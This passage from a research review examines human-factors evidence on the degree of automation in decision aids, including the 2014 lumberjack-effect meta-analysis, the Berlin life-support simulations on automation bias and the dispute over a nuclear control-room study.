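At 70 percent reliability, a command display would have to prevent many more stalls than the status display when both were right to make up for the extra stalls when both were wrong. At 99 percent, preventing one more stall in every 500 correct cases would be enough, so a command display does not need perfect reliability to match the status display on total errors. If each error after wrong advice did ten times as much damage as an error after right advice, the command display would have to prevent one more stall in every 50 correct cases at 99 percent reliability.

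These calculations assume a choice between fixed displays, but a designer can also show how far to trust each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, point out that people who know only an aid's overall reliability have little basis for deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. In another icing experiment, they gave some pilots a continually updated indication of the system's confidence. These pilots had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only the overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Pilots who acted on wrong advice could therefore sometimes still correct the mistake, at least when the aircraft's reaction revealed the problem in time to try the opposite response.

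## The 2014 meta-analysis of degree of automation

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey is the main evidence for the lumberjack effect, which is named after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". It combined 18 experiments, including the three that compared diagnoses with recommendations.

Individual experiments had given conflicting results on whether the saying holds for automation. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment supported it, others found no such trade-off, and Endsley and Kiris (1995) concluded that a medium level of automation left people best able to take over. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled the experiments, hoping to settle the matter and learn the shape of the trade-off. If performance after a failure stays level up to some degree of automation and then drops, a designer could automate up to that point without making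 people worse at handling failures.

### From experiments to ranks

The researchers searched databases and journals from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They kept experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, giving an unaided condition rank 0. The scale can't rank a high level of automation at an early stage against a low level at a later one, but none of the experiments made that comparison.

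They then sorted the measures into six outcomes. One was routine performance on the main task, which could be measured by the time taken to identify a fault in one experiment and by the accuracy of decisions in another. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions by performance. They treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

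An invented experiment with three conditions illustrates the procedure. All the differences are significant except those between 84 and 88 percent and between 70 and 66 percent.

| Condition | Degree of automation | Accuracy while the aid works | Rank | Accuracy after it breaks down | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 70% | 1 | 70% | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 84% | 2.5 | 66% | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis and recommendation | 2 | 88% | 2.5 | 50% | 1 |

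Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by taking the conditions in pairs. A pair agrees if the more automated condition did better and disagrees if it did worse. With a correction for tied performance, the formula is:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs)/√(all pairs × untied pairs)

While the aid works, two of the three pairs agree and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. After the breakdown, two pairs disagree and one is tied, so tau is −0.82. The value 0.816 recurs in the paper's table of individual results.

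Finally, the researchers averaged the taus for each outcome, weighting every study equally, and tested whether each mean differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

### The benefit is better established than the cost

| Outcome | Studies | Mean tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, main task | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance, main task | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
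| Routine performance, other tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Return-to-manual performance, other tasks | 3 | 0 | – |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

In 12 of 16 studies, routine performance improved as the degree of automation increased, and it got worse in only one. Return-to-manual performance got worse in five of nine studies. Of the other four, three had a tau at or near zero and one had a positive tau.

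Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues wrote that the results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack hypothesis. That is a fair description of the evidence that more automation improves routine performance, but it somewhat overstates the evidence that more automation worsens return-to-manual performance and situation awareness. Their tests were one-tailed, meaning that only differences in the predicted direction counted. A two-tailed test doubles the p-values, to about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the individual taus, are 0.24 to 0.78 for routine performance and −0.70 to 0.02 for return-to-manual performance.

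Even these intervals assume that the studies are independent, but the nine with return-to-manual results come from three overlapping groups of authors. The four that Endsley, Kaber or both worked on have a mean tau of −0.31. The three with Parasuraman as an author have a mean of zero, and the two from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin have a mean of −0.91. Because the results cluster by group, they provide less evidence than nine independent results would.

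Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reported the results of the four studies whose participants were not students. Only one of them, on air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and its tau was zero. Researchers later disputed whether the effect holds for professionals doing their own work.

### Direction without size

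Tau does not measure how far performance fell, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean a drop of 34 percent or a third of a standard deviation. In the invented experiment, tau would still have been −0.82 if accuracy after the breakdown had been 10 percent with the recommending aid instead of 50. It would also have been −0.82 if accuracy had dropped by only three percentage points, provided the experiment had enough participants to make that drop significant.

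The possible values of tau also depend on the number of conditions. An experiment with two conditions can contribute only 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. With three conditions, a significant difference between the most automated condition and the other two gives 0.82. A study with a tau of −1 may therefore have found a smaller loss than a study with a tau of −0.82.

Small experiments pull the averages towards zero, because real differences that are not statistically significant count as ties. The researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated some trends for this reason. The impact scores behind the 70 percent threshold had the same weakness. These taus do not show how widely the effects of degree of automation vary.

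Tau also doesn't show where on the scale a change occurs. In the invented experiment, the gain in routine performance came entirely from having an aid, since the recommendation added nothing significant to the diagnosis. If the diagnosis alone had made no difference and the recommendation had produced the whole gain, tau would still have been 0.82. Many of the experiments had an unaided condition, so part of the +0.51 may simply mean that people do better with a working aid than without one. Likewise, part of the −0.34 may mean that people who have had any automation do worse without it than people who never had it. This differs from the lumberjack effect, in which people who had more automation do worse than people who had less.

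The meta-analysis covered 18 studies, and its clearest finding was that performance improved while the automation worked. Later papers have not always distinguished between its outcomes. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review of research on adaptive interfaces, describes it as covering 14 studies and finding that automation had a negative effect on performance overall.

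### Which failures the analysis counted

In the meta-analysis, "failure performance" means return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task when the automation breaks down completely and they have to take over. It doesn't cover how people handle wrong output from an aid that is still working.

The researchers counted commission and omission errors as measures of situation awareness, because they reasoned that someone who makes either error has not realised that the automation made a mistake. They combined these errors with questionnaires and direct tests of awareness, such as pausing a simulation to ask participants about the state of the system. If a study used several of these measures, they merged its rankings into one.

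The mean of −0.29 for this outcome combines errors with answers to questions, so it does not estimate how the conditional error rate, h, changes with degree of automation. People can answer badly and still catch the aid's mistakes. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. The individual results are also mixed, as awareness fell with degree of automation in five studies, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

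Some of the best evidence on wrong advice comes from Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, but the table of individual results gives no values from their experiments for return-to-manual performance or situation awareness. These experiments therefore count towards the benefits of automation but not its costs. For example, the stalls that followed wrong icing displays did not affect the −0.34.

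Three of the four researchers have since described the effect more broadly. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) applies it to automation that "fails or commits errors", such as a navigation aid for surgeons that either stops working or misleads them. The mean for return-to-manual performance is evidence only about breakdowns, but the broader claim may well be true, and the experiments on recommendations give it some support.

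### The boundary between analysis and action selection

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for features that might explain why the trade-off was stronger in some studies than in others. The stage of automation made a visible difference, but participants' expertise, the number of tasks they did at once and the design of the display did not. In six studies, the degree of automation varied across the line between information analysis and action selection, so some participants had help only with assessing the situation and others had help with choosing what to do. In these six, the mean tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 overall.

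The researchers called this line a critical boundary, and many later papers cite it. The individual results are less impressive than the −0.90, which makes the change at the boundary look abrupt. Three of the six studies were the experiments on recommendations. The others were Cummings and Mitchell (2007), on supervising several drones; Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), on decision aids and sleep loss; and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

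| Study | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +0.71 | – | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – |
| Rovira and colleagues | +0.84 | – | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | 0 |
| Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch | +0.91 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| Mean | +0.74 | −0.91 | −0.24 |

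On this reading of the table, only two of the six studies measured return-to-manual performance, and the −0.90 is their average. The same three people wrote both papers at the same Berlin laboratory, and two of the three were also authors of the meta-analysis. There is nothing improper in that, and the two results agree. But two experiments from one laboratory can easily share a task, a training procedure and a way of measuring failure, so they are weak grounds for a general rule about all automation. (The six values for routine performance average +0.74, not the published +0.68. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which hardly affects the argument.)

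The overall result depends heavily on the same two studies. Across the other seven, the mean tau for return-to-manual performance is −0.17, which is not statistically significant even in a one-tailed test (p is about 0.14).

The researchers also searched for explanatory features after they had seen the results. When people divide a small set of studies in several ways, one of the divisions may produce a large difference by chance. The distinction between assessing a situation and acting on it has a long history in psychology, so it was not an arbitrary choice, but the finding still needed a new test.

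Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues attributed the boundary to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. In their view, someone who chooses each action stays more aware of the situation and is better prepared to take over. If so, awareness should fall most sharply in studies that cross the boundary. Three of the six studies have values for awareness, and their mean is −0.24, slightly weaker than the overall −0.29.

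The researchers also pointed out that two studies with a strong trade-off between routine and return-to-manual performance, Kaber and colleagues (2000) and the 2012 Berlin experiments, both found a marked loss of awareness. They described these trade-offs as the strongest of all, but the 2011 Berlin study had a stronger one, with taus of +1 and −1, and found no effect on awareness. Across the seven studies that measured both awareness and return-to-manual performance, the taus for the two measures correlate at about 0.67. This fits the explanation but isn't significant with only seven studies.

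### A later experiment across the same line

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used many more participants to compare aids on either side of the boundary. In a simulated air traffic control task, 204 students had to keep aircraft from coming too close together. For half the students, the aid highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided which pairs were in conflict and moved one aircraft in each. For the other half, the aid found and resolved the conflicts itself. Each aid handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

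Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, an effect of 0.46 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved. Under the meta-analysis's procedure, response time would score −1 and accuracy would score zero. A moderate delay thus produces the most extreme tau possible, and a reader who saw only the −1 might assume a much larger effect.

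Griffiths and colleagues call this return-to-manual performance, but the aid kept running and students had to notice that it had missed something. An unresolved conflict is an omission error in this report's terms, and the experiment found no reliable difference in h for omissions. It also didn't test the whole trade-off, because it didn't measure how well students and aids dealt with conflicts while the automation worked.

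The delay has at least two possible causes. Students whose aid resolved conflicts for them may have watched the traffic less closely. They also had less practice during the session than the other group, which resolved the remaining 24 conflicts by hand. The difference matters for design because occasional manual practice might make up for the lack of practice but not for the reduced attention.

### Whether early-stage automation is free of cost

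A boundary at action selection suggests automating the gathering and analysis of information as much as possible and leaving decisions to people. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) takes the meta-analysis to show that such automation typically improves routine performance without harming performance after a failure.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues wrote that no degree of automation is low enough to bring benefits without any harm to performance. They suggested only that the risk was probably fairly low if people stayed involved in choosing actions. Their data couldn't have shown that early-stage automation is harmless. The mean effect in the seven studies that did not cross the boundary was weak and nonsignificant, but with so few small studies, that doesn't rule out a real loss. Some of those studies also varied how much the automation did in making decisions, so they are not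 a sample of early-stage aids.

The rule is even less safe to apply to aids that give wrong output, such as the arrow in the headset experiment. An aid can mislead a person while it is running without affecting their manual skill.

### Attention and workload in partly automated cars

Studies of driving provide a larger body of evidence on two of the outcomes. Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises, so they automate action implementation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with a total of 1,482 participants. It used effect sizes instead of ranks based on significance.

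In the 2014 meta-analysis, automation had a weak effect on workload, with six studies showing a decrease, four no change and two an increase. Research on drivers found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving, and workload rose in some of the experiments. This casts some doubt on the assumption that people have less to do when automation does more, because supervising a system can also be work.

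Drivers looked away from the road more often when the automation was on, and they were more likely to do other things, such as using a phone. That fits the idea behind the lumberjack effect, that people shift their attention away from the automated task and then know less about that task when they have to take over. But Vasta and Biondi compared one degree of automation with none, so they can't show that higher degrees draw more attention away. They also excluded studies that looked only at the moment when the driver takes back control. Their results cover what drivers do before a failure and don't include an error rate after one.

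### The case against medium automation

Endsley and Kiris had suggested that designers should aim for a medium level of automation, which would help people while keeping them involved. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues rejected this as a general rule. They argued that as the degree of automation increases, routine performance tends to improve and return-to-manual performance tends to decline, so no level is clearly best and designers have to choose which kind of performance matters more.

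Tau is poorly suited to testing the older idea, however, because it measures whether an outcome keeps rising or keeps falling as the degree of automation increases. If people with a medium aid take over best, people with no aid come second, and people with a highly automated aid do worst, performance rises with automation in one of the three pairs and falls in the other two, so tau is −0.33. If the highly automated group came second and the unaided group last, tau would be +0.33. An average of such values could be close to zero even if medium automation were best in every experiment.

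A medium degree of automation can also be best when both outcomes follow the lumberjack pattern perfectly. In the invented example below, more automation always means fewer errors while the aid works and more errors after it breaks down.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 hours while the aid works | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Chance of an error after each breakdown | 10% | 15% | 40% |
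| Total errors with 4 breakdowns per 1,000 hours | 20.4 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Total errors with 20 breakdowns | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| Total errors with 200 breakdowns | 40 | 42 | 90 |

However often breakdowns happen, the taus are +1 for routine performance and −1 for performance after a breakdown. But the highest degree of automation is best when breakdowns are rare, the medium degree when they are more common, and the lowest when they happen all the time. If an error after a breakdown were five times as serious as a routine error, the medium aid would already be best at four breakdowns per 1,000 hours.

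Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues wrote that a designer should weigh the benefits of reliable automation against the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. They listed the small number of studies and the use of ranks among the limits of their work, and said they couldn't tell whether the trade-off was linear. To fill in the table for a real system, a designer would need error rates for each degree of automation, which the meta-analysis can't provide.

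The meta-analysis recommends that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a breakdown would be serious, which is narrower advice than the lumberjack image suggests. The recommendation rests largely on the two Berlin studies. It concerns readiness to take over after a breakdown, so following it may not help people notice that a working aid is wrong.

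## A life-support simulation in which wrong diagnoses were followed at every degree of automation

The first of Manzey and colleagues' two 2012 experiments is one of the few to measure routine performance, responses to a wrong diagnosis and performance after a return to manual control in the same people. It is also one of the Berlin studies used as evidence for the supposed boundary at action selection.

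Fifty-six engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until one of nine possible faults occurred, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. An alarm then came on, and the student had to work out the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair took a minute, during which the student or the automation had to keep the affected subsystem stable. After a wrong order, the warning light stayed red and the student had to try again, so students could recover from a commission error.

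Students could check a diagnosis against the system's readings, but they had to click on a tank, flow meter or history graph to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm most diagnoses, but the most complex faults also required students to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

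One group of 14 students worked without an aid. A second group had an aid that diagnosed each fault. A third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and a fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Everyone had spent a 4.5-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand. The experimenters told the aided groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

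The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. All groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed an extra one, so it was about 95 percent reliable. The table shows how many students got that extra fault wrong, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

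| Group | Wrong diagnosis | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 | 7.1% | 1 to 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 42.9% | 21 to 67% |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 | 50.0% | 27 to 73% |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and execution | 5 of 14 | 35.7% | 16 to 61% |

The unaided group faced the same fault at the same point in the session, a control that the headset experiment lacked. Thirteen of the group's 14 members diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Across the three aided groups, 18 of 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, a conditional error rate, h, of 0.43. An exact test comparing 18 of 42 with one of 14 gives a p-value of about 0.02.

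### How large a difference the experiment could have missed

Commission errors did not differ significantly among the three aids, and students using the most automated one made the fewest. Together, the 28 students using the two aids that recommended actions made 12 errors, or 42.9 percent, the same rate as with the aid that only diagnosed.

With so few people, however, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 29 percentage points fewer errors with recommendations to 28 points more. In the icing experiment, wrong commands raised the stall rate by at most 22 points more than wrong diagnoses did. The Berlin results are consistent with a difference that large in either direction.

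The experiment would have had an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference only if the true error rate with the two recommending aids had been at least about 85 percent, twice the rate with the diagnostic aid. Detecting a difference of 22 points would have taken about 80 people per group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that h does not double when automation extends from analysis to action selection, but poor evidence that h stays the same.

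All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, and all students could open the same readings, so a recommendation did not hide what they needed to check. If recommendations do harm mainly by hiding the reasons behind them, the groups using these aids should have made about equally many errors. That explanation may not fit the icing experiment, though, because Manzey and colleagues describe its command display as showing the icing condition as well as the response, while Bragg and colleagues do not.

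### What the most automated aid did change

Students with any of the aids chose the right repair first time for nearly all the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. The unaided group did so for 91 percent of faults in the same blocks. If e, the error rate when the aid is right, is zero and h, the error rate when it is wrong, is 0.43, an aided student would send about 0.4 wrong first repairs over the 19 faults, compared with 1.7 for an unaided student. The two would make equally many errors if the aid were about 79 percent reliable and h stayed the same, though people who saw the aid fail that often would probably check it more carefully.

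With the most automated aid, oxygen was out of range for 103 seconds on average, compared with 143 seconds for the diagnostic aid and 138 for the one that also listed actions. This is unsurprising, because only the most automated aid helped to stabilise the affected subsystem. Its users also sent the correct repair order sooner, after 21 seconds instead of 28, although all three groups received the same diagnoses.

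Manzey and colleagues connect this speed to less thorough checking. On the most complex faults, students with the most automated aid usually opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions needed to settle the diagnosis. Some of the seven-second difference may instead be due to the repair step, since this group only had to confirm a plan while the others had to find the repair order in a menu.

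Their less thorough checking did not lead to more commission errors. But the experiment included only one wrong diagnosis, so it can't show how the groups would compare on faults of different complexity.

A drawback of the most automated aid did appear in the last block, when all the students worked by hand again. They diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first block, and faster. The two groups that had kept stabilising the subsystems themselves had become considerably better at it, while the group whose aid had done this for them had become slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined those first two groups, an analysis they chose after seeing the results.

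The loss was limited to the one skill that only the most automated aid had handled for its users. That group's performance had barely changed since the first block, so the loss came more from missed practice than from forgetting. More automation made people worse at taking over from the aid, but it did not make them measurably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

The 2014 meta-analysis nevertheless gives this study a tau of −0.707 for situation awareness, an outcome that included commission errors. With four conditions, tau takes this value only if three conditions tie and the one at either end of the automation scale differs from them, which gives −3/√(6 × 3). So either the unaided group did best and the three aided groups tied, or the most automated group did worst and the other three tied.

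The first ranking matches the number of commission errors, which was one in the unaided group and between five and seven in each aided group. In that case, the −0.707 reflects the harm from having any aid rather than from having more automation. The second ranking could come from the measures of checking. Students with the most automated aid sent repair orders sooner than those with the diagnostic aid, and they completed fewer checks on complex faults than either of the other aided groups. But the unaided group had no diagnoses to check, so the researchers would have had to assume its rank. The meta-analysis doesn't break down the −0.707.

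### Looking at evidence without taking it in

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to detect the aid's error. The other seven had skipped part of the necessary check.

These 11 students account for 26 of the 43 percentage points in h, and their errors belong to the cq term in h = b + cq. Even if all 24 students who caught the error had checked everything, 11 of 35 complete checks would have failed, so q, the share of complete checks that fail, was at least 0.31. In Schuler's experiment with threat alerts, people got only about 4 to 9 percent of checked alerts wrong.

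While the aid was right, students who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the readings contradicted the aid, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare the misses to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. They think it unlikely that students misunderstood the readings, because the students had trained thoroughly and the evidence was unequivocal. The unaided group's near-perfect result supports this view. But students may have slowed down because they noticed the contradiction, so the times show who noticed it but don't explain why the others didn't.

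The second experiment asked people directly what they had seen. Eighty-eight engineering students used the most automated aid, and the simulation stopped as soon as they had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end. The experimenters then asked which readings they had opened and how the critical values related to one another. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, first reported the answers. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

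| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Left out part of the necessary check | 6 |
| Opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Reported the contradictory evidence correctly but still followed the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. They may have seen what they expected, or they may have paid little attention and inferred the flow from the diagnosis when asked. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

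Of the 11, only the student in the last row clearly knew about the contradiction and still followed the aid, which is how people often imagine automation bias. That student could give no clear reason for doing so. An employer who monitored clicks would have rated five of the 11 as diligent, and requiring users to open every reading before confirming would not have helped those five.

Incomplete checking mattered more in other experiments with the same simulation. In the 2011 Berlin study on sleep loss, rested students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened only 62 percent of the necessary readings on average, while those who caught it had opened all of them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that about a fifth of the people who erred had checked everything, compared with 11 of 18 in the 2012 experiment. The groups are small, but the results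 vary enough that a designer can't assume whether incomplete checking or errors despite complete checking will be more common.

### How a witnessed failure changes later checking

The second experiment in the 2012 paper also tested whether people check more after seeing the aid fail. Half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, the aid then gave some students five correct diagnoses and others 20 before the final wrong one.

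| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had already seen a failure made far fewer commission errors. The published test gives a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test, which is safer with only 11 errors, gives one just under 0.05. The benefit is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

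Reichenbach and colleagues expected a long run of correct diagnoses to make people careless. They reasoned that each correct diagnosis raises trust, so people check less, and when nothing goes wrong they learn that checking less is safe. But the students who had never seen a failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though that difference could easily be chance. Twenty faults in two hours may be too few to produce the carelessness that operators could develop over months or years.

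Among the students with the longer session, an early failure sharply reduced trust in the aid. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but their checking showed no matching decline. Throughout the session, they opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had seen no failure. An operator's stated trust in an aid may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

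These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experimenters explicitly warned all the students to check, and many still followed the wrong diagnosis. Students who had also seen the aid fail once made this error less often than those who had only been warned, but some still made it.

People may also check more when they doubt themselves. In the sleep-loss study, 32 students used either the diagnostic aid or the most automated one, once during the day and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions and then a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. At night, students opened more of the necessary readings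 and spent about three seconds longer on each diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the students were compensating for their tiredness.

As in the 2012 experiment, commission errors did not differ significantly between the aids, though only eight students used each aid in each condition. Tired students were better at catching their aid's errors. But students who had used the most automated aid again did worse when they went back to working by hand. They took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day, which was not true of students who had used the diagnostic aid.

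### Wrong advice and missing advice

Seeing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. Bahner and colleagues gave students an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended actions. During training, half the students saw it miss two of ten faults, and the rest only heard that it could fail. In the main session of 14 faults, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The analysis covered 23 students.

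| | Saw misses in training | Only heard about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Students who had already seen the aid miss faults made far fewer omission errors at first. By the second missed fault, the other group did almost as well, presumably because they had learned from the first. But when the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The first group looked at the system more often between alarms but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others.

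Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier study from the same laboratory found the reverse. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable, so training that demonstrates only missed faults may leave them just as likely to follow wrong advice.

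Rates of commission error also varied widely between experiments with similar tasks. Manzey and colleagues cite 21 percent for one of the Bahner studies and 75 percent for the other (the 74 percent above, rounded up). Each study had only about two dozen participants, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. Some participants in the 21 percent study had seen wrong diagnoses in training, which may explain part of it. Either figure alone would be a poor estimate of h for a new system, even one that closely resembled the simulation.

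*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) directly compared wrong advice with missing advice in another process-control simulation. Participants worked through several trials with a perfect aid, and then the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. A third group never had an aid. Both failures came as a surprise, whereas in earlier comparisons participants had expected one more than the other.

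Wrong advice and missing advice both made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The 2012 Berlin experiment fits this pattern. Once the aids were gone, students diagnosed faults as well as they had before using them, but 43 percent had accepted the wrong diagnosis while using the aids.

The first missed fault in the Bahner experiment looks like an exception, because 80 percent of the students without experience of misses overlooked it. Both the alarm and the diagnosis were missing, so students had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. In the last block of the 2012 experiment, an alarm still signalled each fault, and students only had to work out its cause. Missing advice may be fairly harmless when people know they need to make a decision, but much more dangerous when the lack of an alarm leads them to think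 they don't.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that decision aids show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain. If an aid kept its alarm but marked a doubtful diagnosis as doubtful, people might respond more as they do when advice is missing and work out the cause themselves. This would help only when the aid's confidence fell before it made an error.

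## The nuclear control-room study and the dispute over the lumberjack effect

The students in the Berlin experiments learned to run their simulated life-support system in a single training session. Researchers disagree about whether such results apply to professional operators of complex systems, and much of the argument concerns one experiment in a simulated nuclear control room.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. The experiment was not designed to test the effect. Eight crews of three worked through four scenarios, one by hand and three with a computerised procedure system that did progressively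 more of the work. Such a system guides operators through a written procedure and can carry out some of the steps itself.

Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the pressure relief system, in which 16 pilot valves had to open and close. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close a second valve, the block valve, on the same line. A new disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, then triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

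| Measure | Change with more automation | Lumberjack prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | None detected | Slower after a failure |
| Task performance | None detected | Worse after a failure |
| Workload | None detected | Lower in routine work |
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | Worse, though disputed |
| Operators' rating of their difficulty with the procedure | More difficulty | More difficulty, though disputed |

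Jamieson and Skraaning emphasised the improvement in awareness, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. A steady upward trend over the four conditions accounted for 30 percent of the variation in awareness scores (p = 0.01). *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier talk by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), reports a borderline result for the overall test of any difference between the conditions (F = 2.68 with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, p = 0.05). The usual formula, 3F/(3F + 63), converts this to about 11 percent of the variation. On the same basis, automation accounted for 41 percent of the variation in rated cooperation and 20 percent in rated difficulty, so the operators' complaints about automation were a stronger result than their improved awareness.

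The analysis apparently counted the 24 operators individually and allowed for three roles in a crew, since 3 × (24 − 3) gives the reported 63 degrees of freedom. Counting crews would have given 21. Members of a crew see the same events and talk to each other, so their scores are not fully independent, and the evidence for better awareness is probably weaker than its p-value implies. The same caution applies to the ratings, but the effect on cooperation is large enough that it would probably remain if crews were counted instead.

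### Whether the aid failed

Wickens and colleagues published five objections in 2020. The first was that a valve in the plant had failed, while the procedure system worked as designed. They would have expected a test in which the procedure system shut down, suggested wrong steps or failed to report a critical state of the relief system. An aid that helps people manage faults might well help them more when it is more automated, as long as the aid itself does not fail.

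Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve also disabled the aid. The procedure system signalled the valves to close, but one stayed open, and the system could not go on to the next step because that step's preconditions had not been met. Crews then had to manage without it. Even a critic who accepted most of the other objections rejected this one, arguing that many real automation failures begin with a fault elsewhere.

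The experiment is relevant to crews that lose an aid's help partway through a job. It doesn't provide a value for the conditional error rate, h, because the scenario did not call for the procedure system to give wrong advice. A procedure that stops halfway may also alert the crew that something is wrong, which a false report that all the valves had closed would not do.

Another objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge in their 2020 paper. Without that measure, it can't test the trade-off that the lumberjack effect describes. They also changed how they classified the result. In a 2018 position paper, they listed what appears to be the same experiment in a table of studies, with a zero for routine performance and a blank for return-to-manual performance. By 2020 they were treating the absence of an effect as a result about failure.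 Either classification counts against half of the lumberjack effect, but the change shows how hard it is to classify a situation in which the plant has failed and the aid is following its instructions.

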